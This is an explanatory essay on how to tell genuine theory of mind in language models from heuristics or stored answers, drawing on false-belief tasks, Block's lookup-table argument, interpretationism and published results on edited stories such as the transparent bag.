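# When Is Machine Mindreading Genuine? Criteria for Telling It from Heuristics

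## What it means to ask whether a machine really reads minds

Mindreading is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to someone and use them to predict or explain what that person does. Psychologists more often call it theory of mind, a phrase David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees. François Quesque, a psychologist who worked on a recent lexicon of the field, told The Transmitter that its contributors now prefer "mentalizing" because "theory of mind" first meant a naive theory of how minds work and only later came to mean an ability. Researchers use all three names for much the same thing.

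Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer many questions about what people believe and want. Researchers disagree over whether the models do this by mindreading or by shortcuts that happen to give the right answer. Some of this disagreement is about what the models do, but a good part is about what would count as "really" reading minds. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complains that researchers have built systems and tests without first settling on a formal definition of mindreading.

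### The moved object

The usual test, which psychologists call a false-belief task, is a short story in which a character believes something untrue, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first one in 1983, with a puppet named Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adopted the puppet method to study autistic children, and their version, with Sally and Anne, became the standard one. As Leslie (2000) tells it, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she returns.

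Sally will look in the basket. Leslie points out that this prediction depends on her wanting the marble and believing that it is in the basket. The story is useful because her belief is false, so anyone who answers from the facts alone will say "the box", as young children do. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children worldwide go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years.

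Language models now pass these tests easily. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on stories of this kind, including harder ones about what one character thinks another believes. Every model except Grok-3-mini got full marks, which required a correct explanation as well as a correct answer. Grok-3-mini mixed up what two characters knew in one of the harder stories.

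But a right answer can have several causes. The model may have represented Sally's belief and worked out what she would do. Or it may have matched the story to the many retellings in its training text, a possibility that de Haan and colleagues raise; some of the reasoning they collected contained remarks such as "this is a classic example of a false belief test". *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) adds a subtler possibility. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model could correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. In a multiple-choice test, a model might choose the correct option just because it shares more words with the question than the wrong ones do.

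### What mindreading requires, and a rule that does without it

To separate these causes one needs some idea of what the real thing involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), in its November 2025 revision, gives three minimal requirements. A mindreader must

1. represent and attribute attitudes, at least belief and desire;
2. represent and attribute the contents of those attitudes;
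3. appreciate how the attitudes relate to one another.

In Sally's case the attitude is belief, rather than hope or imagination, and its content is that the marble is in the basket. The third requirement covers the step from this belief and her desire for the marble to a search of the basket, and would also cover her surprise at finding it empty. The entry allows weaker versions, under which a creature that can attribute seeing but not believing might still count as a limited kind of mindreader. The requirements also don't specify how a mindreader meets them. Theory-theory, the view that people understand one another by applying a theory of everyday psychology, is one account of how people do so.

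A heuristic, by contrast, is a rule that gives the right answer in a limited range of cases without tracking what the person believes. For example, the psychologist William Fabricius and his colleagues think that many preschoolers use a rule they call perceptual access reasoning. Under this rule, a person who did not see what happened does not know where the object is, and a person who does not know will get it wrong. Sally did not see the marble being moved to the box, so she does not know where it is and will look in the wrong place, which must be the basket because there are only two places. The child gives the right answer without considering where Sally thinks the marble is. The rule does involve a mental state of a sort, ignorance, but that state has no content about baskets or boxes, so the rule does not meet the second requirement.

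A small change to the story reveals the rule. Medical Xpress (2021) describes a version in which Maxi's mother comes in while he is away but leaves the chocolate in the blue box, where he put it. Maxi's belief is now true, so he should look there. Young children say he will look in the green box, as the rule predicts. A third hiding place should also make the task harder for anyone using the rule, because "the wrong place" no longer identifies a single answer. The monograph *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* has a chapter on three-option tasks. Fabricius concludes that children do not understand mental representation until they are six or seven. This is a minority position, since most developmental psychologists put the understanding of false belief between three and five. Whatever is true of children, any respondent could be using the rule.

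One can repair the rule to say "Name the place where the character last saw the object", which handles both the moved chocolate and the chocolate that stays put. This version fails if someone telephones Sally to tell her about the move, but one can repair it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a "logical problem" in the study of animal minds, because whatever an animal does, one can look for an explanation that doesn't assume it attributes mental states to others. Some philosophers and psychologists think that experiments can never rule out such explanations. Others, including Cecilia Heyes, are more hopeful. In 1998 she proposed looking for animals that project their own experience onto others.

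The problem is real but easy to overstate. Each repair makes the deflationary explanation more complicated, because the list of rules grows with every new kind of story, while a single ability to work out what Sally believes would cover them all. And a rule that combined everything Sally had seen, heard and inferred with what she wanted would be hard to tell apart from a representation of her beliefs. The deflationary explanation would then be more or less the same as the one it was supposed to replace.

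### Three things that "the model has theory of mind" can mean

Hu and colleagues trace much of the quarrel over language models to an ambiguity. They write *A* for the actions someone observes, *M* for the mental states that people infer from those actions, and *f* for the computation that takes people from one to the other, so that *f*(*A*) = *M*. A language model given the same observations performs some computation *f′* and arrives at *M′*. A researcher who credits the model with theory of mind may then mean any of three things:

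- The model's answers match people's, or *M* = *M′*.
- The model gets its answers by the same computation as people, or *f* = *f′*.
- The computation is the same and is also theory-like. It contains a model of how mental states produce actions, and runs that model backwards to find the states most likely to lie behind an action.

Each claim includes the one above it and adds something. Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to show how far apart the first two can be. In that test, an animal or a child with a red dot on the forehead looks in a mirror, and touching one's own forehead counts as a sign of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would teach us nothing about self-recognition in robots or children.

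The ambiguity helps to explain why published findings conflict. Most studies that credit models with theory of mind compare answers, while most sceptical ones use altered stories to show that the computation differs from the human one, so both camps can be right. Hu and colleagues think that tests should target the computation. De Haan and colleagues, following Alan Turing, treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, although they accept that brittle answers can show that a skill is not real.

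Comparing a machine with people is useful, but neither "same answers" nor "same computation" quite captures what it means for a machine to attribute mental states. The second reading makes human beings the standard, and nobody is sure what people do. They may apply a theory, simulate the other person with their own decision-making, or go straight from visible features to a mental state. If people simulate, a machine that worked just as they do would satisfy the second reading and fail the third. A machine that represented Sally's belief and desire by a route no human uses would fail the second reading and still meet the encyclopedia's three requirements. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear what would make a pattern of activity spread across a network "the same" as a computation that psychologists describe in symbols.

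### When a test is a test of mindreading

Psychologists had doubts about their theory-of-mind tests well before anyone gave them to language models. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic measures and found that most do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state. They set two conditions for a valid task, which several papers on language models have since adopted.

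The first condition, non-merging, is that the task must force the respondent to keep the other person's mental state apart from their own. *FANToM* (2023), a set of test conversations for language models, illustrates this with a television remote. If you and a friend both think the remote is on the sofa, and you say your friend thinks so, nobody can tell whether you consulted your friend's belief or your own. The second condition, mentalizing, is that no simpler process can explain success.

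The first condition has to be adjusted for a machine, because it is doubtful that a language model has a point of view of its own. *FANToM* uses a difference in information instead. The model receives the whole conversation, including parts that some characters missed, and has to keep that information separate from what the characters know. For the second condition, the test includes wrong answers that share many words with the conversation, so matching words leads to errors.

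*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports that Quesque and Rossetti judged false-belief tasks to meet both conditions, unlike tests in which people recognise mental states from perceptual cues. That verdict seems generous, at least for stories with two hiding places, because perceptual access reasoning, a simpler process, can also produce the right answer. Researchers can check the second condition only against the simpler processes they have thought of, and language models add another candidate because their training text may contain the test itself. De Haan and colleagues doubt that models pass by recognising a "classic" test, because recognition would not explain why newer models also improved on other tasks. This is a fair argument against recognition as the whole explanation, but it does not rule out that recognition helps with the Sally story.

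Even a valid task tests only part of the ability. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide the ability into two steps. The first is deciding whether a situation calls for mindreading and how deep it should go, and the second is drawing the correct inference. Asking a respondent where Sally will look largely settles the first step.

### How a language model gets from a story to an answer

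Before a language model can process Sally's story, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The network recalculates these lists at each of its layers, often several dozen, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The numbers at the end of "Sally will look in the" can therefore reflect who moved the marble and who was out of the room. The numbers the network computes at each layer are called activations. From the last layer's activations, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, perhaps "basket", adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each layer's calculations depend on another set of numbers, the parameters, which developers adjust during training, first so that the model predicts the next token in enormous amounts of text and later so that it gives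 useful answers. Developers also train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and those steps become part of the text from which the model computes its answer.

Nobody writes a rule about beliefs in this ordinary kind of training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that whatever ability the models have comes from regularities in language and not from a built-in theory of mind. This is surely right about the source of the ability, but it leaves open what training has produced. The activations might contain a representation of what Sally believes, something like the children's rule, traces of similar stories, or several of these.

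### Four criteria, and two ways to use them

Researchers have proposed various marks of genuine mindreading. Four of them matter most for language models:

- Under counterfactual robustness, the answer changes when an edit to the story changes what the character would believe, and stays the same when the edit does not.
- Generalisation means that the model still answers correctly when the belief structure is new to it, that is, the pattern of who saw, heard or inferred what, and who has beliefs about whose beliefs.
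- Consistency holds when the model's predictions of what people will do, and its inferences from what they did back to what they believed or wanted, fit one and the same account of how minds produce behaviour.
- The causal-role criterion asks for an internal state that stands for the character's belief and helps to produce the answer, so that changing the state changes the answer in the way one would predict.

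Each of these criteria can be treated as evidence of mindreading or as part of what mindreading is, and arguments about machines often shift between the two. For comparison, a high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, while a raised body temperature is the fever itself. A broken thermometer can indicate a fever that isn't there or miss one that is, but a patient whose temperature is normal does not have a fever.

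Robustness seems to be evidence of mindreading rather than part of it. Hu and colleagues point out that altered stories also tend to be longer, with more characters or unfamiliar words, so a model that fails on one may have failed for any of these reasons rather than because it lost track of the character's belief. Consistency has a better claim to be part of mindreading itself, at least in some minimal form, because the encyclopedia's third requirement already includes a grasp of how attitudes relate. Whether causal role is part of mindreading or only evidence of it depends on what "has theory of mind" means. Hu and colleagues use it to ask about the computation itself. But if acting as if one had a skill counts as having it, facts about activations can at most help predict how the model will answer next time.

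Behaviour is still useful evidence when the computation is what matters. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) start from the point that a person and a model can make identical choices by different processes. They had both play a repeated game as an employee who chooses to work or shirk, against a computer employer that chooses whether to inspect. They then compared several mathematical accounts of how the choices arose. In one, the player learns only which choices have brought rewards. In another, the player uses the employer's past moves to predict what the employer will do. A third adds the player's expectation of how the employer will react to the player's own moves. The third account fitted the human players best.

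Scores alone would have been a poor guide to how the model made its choices. When the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the employer's move before each choice, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Comparing how well different accounts explain the whole sequence of choices gives a better idea of the process behind them, but only among the processes the researchers thought to include.

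## A machine that passes by looking up stored answers

Comparing accounts of someone's choices, as Sohail and colleagues did, only helps if different processes sometimes lead to different choices. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a case where they would not, a machine that answers whatever anyone types as an intelligent person would but only looks up stored replies.

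Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, people can type only so much, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a large team of programmers writing out every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. To make the replies convincing, they write what one particular person would say, perhaps Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

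Suppose the judge types in the story of Sally and the marble and asks where she will look. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins this way and prints the next line, "In the basket". A programmer, not the machine, thought about Sally's belief, perhaps years earlier. If the judge adds that Sally watched the move through the keyhole, the machine finds a different conversation and prints "In the box". With careful programmers, it would get every edited story right, handle any pattern of who saw what, and predict actions that fit its explanations. Of the four criteria, only causal role would count against it. The machine keeps track of its place in the conversation, but that place is different for every story. It therefore has no state that recurs whenever Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, and so nothing that represents her belief.

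Block argues from the machine as follows:

1. On the view he is attacking, anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever people type is intelligent. By "intelligent" he means able to think or reason at all, rather than clever.
2. The table gives the machine this capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

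The argument depends mostly on its third step. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that if it makes a good pun, the credit belongs to whoever wrote the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, the games are no evidence that he is a genius. But Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come about by cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow from. He thinks its processing is too elementary to count as intelligent, though he admits that he can't say much about the richer kind of processing that intelligence requires.

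Block's argument rules out one kind of process but does not require any particular alternative. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their psychology worked differently from ours. One can therefore apply his argument to mindreading without holding that a machine must compute as people do.

### Tables that grow after each failure

Hu and colleagues make a similar point with much smaller tables. Their robot, which raises its arm when it sees a red dot, in effect has a table with one entry. They imagine its engineer claiming that either the robot recognises itself or the mirror test doesn't work for people either. Both options could be false. People don't follow the robot's rule, so passing the test may be evidence of self-recognition in people but not in the robot. In 2024, after GPT-4 had solved 75% of his false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds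 do, Kosinski similarly concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tasks do not measure it in humans. The robot example shows that the tasks could also measure theory of mind in humans without measuring it in language models.

Their other analogy is a program that "multiplies" by looking up pairs of numbers in a table. Whenever it fails on a problem, it adds the right answer to the table. Its score keeps rising, and it will eventually get everything right if the problems use only a limited range of numbers, but it never learns to multiply. Hu and colleagues worry that something similar, which they call "training away", happens to commercial models. A researcher shows that a model fails on a story, the company trains the model on it, and the model then passes. Writing new stories helps only temporarily, because testing a commercial model on them also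 gives them to the company. They recommend openly available models, which stay the same from one test to the next.

This is a good reason to distrust a model's success on a published story that it used to fail. But the analogy assumes that each correction only adds an entry, and training can change a neural network in other ways. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the kind we use for hours on a clock. At first the network got all its training problems right but did badly on new ones, as a lookup table would. After 10,000 passes through the training problems, it had learned a general method and did well on new problems too. Training then removed its memorised answers.

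### How fast a table of stories grows

The table needed to handle false-belief stories grows quickly with the length of the story. Suppose that Anne stays in a room with five closed containers, one of which holds a marble, and that six other people are in the room at the start. In each sentence of the story, either Anne moves the marble to one of the other four containers, or one of the six people leaves (or comes back, if already outside). Ten events are possible at every point, so there are 10ⁿ different stories of *n* sentences. For each story the machine needs six answers, one for where each person thinks the marble is.

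| Sentences in the story | Possible stories | Storage needed, at one byte per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.6 megabytes |
| 11 | 10¹¹ | 600 gigabytes |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 600 million terabytes |
| 80 | 10⁸⁰ | more bytes than there are atoms in the observable universe, on the usual estimate |

If each event has only one wording, a laptop could hold the table of answers for stories of eleven sentences, but no data centre could hold the table for stories of twenty. Two wordings for each event would make the number of twenty-sentence stories about a million times larger.

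Real conversation would require a far larger table. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, with about a hundred of them in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations. This doesn't affect his argument, because he wants to refute a claim about what intelligence is, and for that the machine only has to be logically possible. He suggests that it might be physically possible too, since the tapes could fit into a space the size of a head if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible. More plausibly, a machine that only had to do as well as a bored and distracted person might manage with a smaller table and some conversational tricks.

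Physical limits matter more when explaining how an actual language model gets its answers. As Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, models are not literally machines of Block's kind, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A model could still have stored Sally's story and many close variants of it, since a table of short, familiar stories needs little storage.

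The table can be made small enough to build if the machine treats stories as the same when they end with the same people in the room, the marble in the same place and everyone holding the same beliefs about it. The machine then has to distinguish at most five million situations, however long the story gets: five places for the marble, times ten possibilities for each of the six people (in the room or out of it, with one of five beliefs). But it is no longer looking up stories. After every sentence, it updates a record of who is present and where each person last saw the marble go, and the same state recurs in every story that leaves people with the same beliefs. This gives it something very like the representation that Block's machine lacked.

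That doesn't make it a mindreader. It would still go wrong if somebody telephoned one of the absent people, just like the rule about where a character last saw the object. A machine that doesn't use a table can therefore still rely on many other shortcuts. One real example is a network, cited by Goldstein and Levinstein, that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its training games covered only three of the four possible opening moves, yet it played equally well after the fourth, so it had not simply memorised games. But Millière and Buckner report later research suggesting that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules.

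### Judging by behaviour

Block's opponents can point out that we decide our friends have beliefs without inspecting their brains. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) builds a theory on how we do decide. To predict what someone will do, we treat them as a rational agent, work out what they ought to believe given their place in the world and what they ought to want, and predict that they will act on those beliefs to get what they want. He calls this the intentional strategy, or adopting the intentional stance. Anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is, he argues, a believer in the fullest sense. He holds that whether the strategy works on something is an objective fact, not a matter of taste, but that we can find out only by using the strategy.

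Goldstein and Levinstein call this view interpretationism. It holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour, provided the behaviour is complex enough to need them. The kind of internal states the system has doesn't directly matter. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take a similar approach to chatbots. They argue that people attribute mental states to one another because this predicts behaviour well without their having to work out the complicated mechanics underneath. We should then ask when it makes sense to treat a model the same way.

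Interpretationism does not count just anything as having a mind. Dennett notes that we can often predict a thing's behaviour from what its designers meant it to do, as we do with an alarm clock. Likewise, anyone who knows the mirror-test robot's one rule can predict its behaviour perfectly, while someone who thought it recognised itself would wrongly expect it to reach for a dot on its shoulder.

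By contrast, if a model really tracked Sally's belief, we could predict its answers even in stories nobody has written yet by assuming that it knows what she believes. These would include answers about where she will look, what she will say if Anne asks her, whether the empty basket will surprise her, and how Anne could keep her from finding out. If no simpler assumption predicted all this, it is hard to see what more the model would need to count as a mindreader. For an interpretationist, coping with edited stories is therefore part of what mindreading is. If a small edit makes the model lose track of Sally's belief, crediting it with knowledge of that belief was a poor way to predict its answers.

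Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether current models meet the standard. They are asking about models' own beliefs and desires, but the difficulty they take most seriously also matters for mindreading. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write poetry. Or perhaps a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs, and the model doesn't always say what it believes. Neither reply helps much with Sally's story, because we could use either to excuse any mistake. If a model gave different answers to two wordings of the story, we could always say that two agents had answered, or that one of the answers was insincere.

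### When the behaviour has no limit

An interpretationist could accept that Block's machine has beliefs or find something wrong with its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, takes the second option and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. One obvious candidate for the fault is the time limit. A machine with a table for one hour has no answers for the second, and any longer table the programmers wrote would also run out.

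Block answers that people also have limits, since nobody could pass a Turing test lasting five hundred years. His critic may reply that people could go on indefinitely if it weren't for death, boredom and limited memory. Block agrees that people probably have such an unlimited capacity and that his machine does not. But he argues that explaining this capacity requires describing mechanisms for language and memory and what they would do if nothing interfered with them, which a behaviourist is not entitled to do.

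Block makes much the same reply to an amendment from Dennett, who proposed that an intelligent system must respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step might need ten times the resources. This too is a condition on internal processing, though a minimal one. Block also finds it ambiguous. Some version of his machine may qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but people may not qualify if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, because human thinking may also only postpone it.

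Block and the interpretationists nearly agree about tables. No finite table of stories can meet a requirement to answer new stories correctly without limit, and Block doesn't claim otherwise. They still disagree about why this matters. Block thinks a table is the wrong kind of process however well it performs, while an interpretationist cares about the process only because it limits what the machine can do.

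The difference shows up in another of Block's examples, a robot whose computer contains a complete theory of your psychology and uses it to deduce what you would say. Such a robot need not run into an exponential explosion, and it would handle any story you would. Block thinks it arguably has no thoughts of its own and only manipulates descriptions of yours, though he says he has not given the full argument. An interpretationist would credit it with understanding Sally. That verdict seems at least as reasonable as Block's here, because the robot's description of your thoughts must include a record that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, and its answer depends on that record.

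The disagreement matters less when testing a language model, because researchers see only hundreds or thousands of answers and have to infer how the model would do on other cases. A thousand correct answers are only weak evidence if they could have come from a table. So even an interpretationist has reason to care what produces the answers, at least as a guide to whether the model will keep succeeding. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for those who think beliefs require internal representations, since researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model. Those who go by behaviour need stories that a stored answer or a simple rule would get wrong.

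## The transparent bag: small changes that should change the answer

Researchers often test whether a language model is following a simple rule by editing a story slightly and asking again. The practice owes much to an exchange between two psychologists in early 2023. In one of the stories that Kosinski (2023) gave models in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Sam finds a bag that she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but its label reads "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. Psychologists call this an unexpected-contents task. Unlike Sally, who is out of the room when the marble moves, Sam is misled by a label.

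GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, did well. It gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% when it had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, and "popcorn" 100% for a sentence about what she sees when she opens it. Kosinski concluded that models could do about as well as nine-year-olds on such tasks. He argued that either models have theory of mind or the standard tests don't measure it, and he chose the first option.

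In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) replied by making the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability. In other versions, it gave "chocolate" 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman also edited a story in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. When he asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a 99% probability.

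These answers suggest that the model tends to answer as if characters in such stories are wrong. But when Ullman had GPT-3.5 complete "She loves eating" in the story of the transparent bag, it was more likely to answer "popcorn" (58%) than "chocolate" (36%), so it wasn't simply repeating the label. An extra space in the text, which he had typed by accident in an earlier version, was enough to make "chocolate" the more likely answer.

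Kosinski then made his test stricter. Each task now has a false-belief story and three variants in which Sam isn't misled, because she opens the bag and looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in the bag. The same four stories are then repeated with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model solves the task only if it correctly answers two questions about each of the eight stories. Someone guessing between two options would get all sixteen answers right about once in 65,000 tries. GPT-4's score of 75% comes from this stricter test, which has forty tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of them.

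Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) turned Ullman's edits into a larger test in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, writing up to four edited versions of each of Kosinski's original stories. On the full set, which also included unedited stories, GPT-4 scored 75% by question but only 57% by story. They concluded that the models relied on shallow heuristics.

### Scoring answers in pairs

One can define counterfactual robustness exactly. For a story *s*, let *b*(*s*) be what the character would believe and *a*(*s*) the model's answer when asked about that belief. Suppose an edit turns *s* into *s′*. A robust model then does two things:

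- If the edit changes the belief, so that *b*(*s*) ≠ *b*(*s′*), the model's answer changes to match: *a*(*s*) = *b*(*s*) and *a*(*s′*) = *b*(*s′*).
- If the edit leaves the belief alone, so that *b*(*s*) = *b*(*s′*), the model gives the same correct answer both times.

Either way, the model has to answer correctly for both bags. Changing its answer is not enough, because a model that answered "popcorn" for the opaque bag and "chocolate" for the transparent one would be wrong both times.

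This suggests scoring answers in pairs. Suppose every bag in a test has a misleading label, and each story with an opaque bag has a twin in which the bag is transparent. A respondent gets credit for a pair only if it answers both correctly.

| Respondent | Opaque bags | Transparent bags | All questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers with the label | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always answers with the contents | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
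| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Tracks what Sam believes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When each question is scored separately, both rules do as well as the coin, and the label rule would do very well on a test with mostly opaque bags. Both rules score zero when the questions are scored in pairs, which is worse than the coin.

Researchers often publish only separate scores for the two kinds of story, but these still limit what the pair score can be. A model that is right about 90% of the opaque bags and 60% of the transparent ones gets both right in at most 60% of the pairs. It gets both right in at least 50%, because its mistakes (10% and 40%) can affect at most half of the pairs.

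Edits that don't change the character's belief reveal other mistakes. The label rule handles them easily, since painting an opaque bag blue doesn't change its label. GPT-3.5's reaction to an extra space, however, is a failure of this kind. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varies what the model is told. A woman puts an object in the blue container, one of four, and leaves. The object then moves to another container, which only some versions name. Her belief is the same in all of them. If naming the new container made a model more likely to predict that she would look there, the model would be confusing what it was told with what she knows.

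We can call a model robust only to the edits someone has tried. The rule "answer with the label unless the bag is transparent" would get every pair in the table right, but would fail if Sam couldn't read. The definition also assumes that we know what the character would believe, which is less obvious for some edits than for others.

### Reasoning models on edited stories

In early 2026, De Haan and colleagues tested four reasoning models on seven of Ullman's edits. They wrote new stories because the models might have seen Ullman's in training. In one, Jake, a shoe enthusiast, finds a see-through box labeled "nike shoes" with children's toys inside. Most stories came with two questions. An answer scored 1 if it was correct and well explained, and 0.5 if it came close or if the model corrected itself when asked why. The table gives the average score for each edit.

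| Edit | Claude | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box is see-through | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The character cannot read | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| A friend has told him what is inside | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| He packed and labelled the box himself | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Someone phones him about the move | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
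| The object moves between transparent containers | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first five edits, the reasoning models scored between 85% and 100% overall, and Claude without reasoning scored 70%. Most of the marks GPT-5 lost were on a question about which way a driver who can't read will turn at a road sign. The story doesn't really give enough information to answer it. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models better at finding answers they could already have found, rather than giving them a new ability.

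Almost every model failed on the last two edits. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu then comes back into the room. De Haan and colleagues expect him to see the flower at once, and suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. But Adu never looks around in the story, and its last sentence is that he doesn't know what happened while he was away, so "on the chest" is a defensible answer for the moment he walks in. The story should have had Adu look around the room, as John does in Ullman's version of this edit.

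Even so, Claude doesn't seem to have considered this. The summary of its reasoning lists who put the flower where and calls the story "a classic false belief task", but doesn't mention what Adu can see. That looks like the habit of expecting characters to be wrong.

The same habit shows up more clearly in slightly older reasoning models. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, from a reworded set of moved-object stories. OpenAI's o3-mini can reason at three levels of effort:

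| Effort | Correct when the belief is false | Correct when the belief is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

The average hardly changes, but with more reasoning effort the model treats nearly every character as mistaken. If each false-belief question were paired with a true-belief one, o3-mini at high effort could get at most 28.5% of the pairs right. More effort did not have this effect on OpenAI's o1, which improved on true beliefs from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort and stayed above 95% on false ones. The newer models may have partly stopped making this error, since they answered correctly about Jake, whose belief about the see-through box is true.

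Models that don't reason at length do worse. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, wrote 1,088 questions covering ten kinds of edit and tested six openly available models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. On average, the models got 67% of the unedited false-belief questions right. Adding irrelevant details to the story left that average at 67%, but making the container transparent, which should change the answer, lowered it to 39%. Llama 3 70B fell from 100% on unedited stories to 43% on transparent containers.

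Asking the models to write out the character's belief after each sentence raised average accuracy to 90% on unedited stories, but only to 44% on stories with transparent containers. It lowered accuracy for some edits, including from 38% to 26% when the character had to infer the contents from what someone else knew about her tastes.

These are all small tests. De Haan and colleagues used one story for each edit, with no unedited version to compare, so their results don't give pair scores. The percentages in Nickel and colleagues' study seem to rest on 14 questions or fewer for each model and kind of edit. Their standard for robustness is low, since a model only has to score above 50% on every kind of edit, barely better than guessing, but none of the six models met it.

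### Was it a heuristic all along?

A model that gets the transparent bag wrong may still have tracked Sam's belief when it answered the original story correctly. A mindreader who overlooked the word "transparent", or didn't see what followed from it, would be left with the original story and would also answer "chocolate".

Hu and colleagues similarly point out that a model may get the edited story wrong because it lacks the information that people can see through transparent plastic, or because it fails to combine this with the information about Sam. The wording may also mislead, since people assume that a storyteller mentions things for a reason, and there seems to be no reason to mention that Sam reads the label if the bag is transparent. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment by Strachan and colleagues in which people also did worse on edited stories, though not as badly as the models.

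In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tried to find which step the model was missing by supplying steps one at a time. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers for each version. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to fill in what she loves eating.

| What the story contains | GPT-4 correct |
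|---|---|
| A "transparent" container | 20% |
| A "see-through" container | 20% |
| A transparent container "that anyone can see inside of" | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so GPT-4 probably understood it already. It did much better when the story had Anna recognise what was inside. The last two versions are controls, which show that most of the improvement didn't come from the story being longer or from just any mention of Anna's mental state. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching the story to familiar ones, but that its grasp of other minds was not robust.

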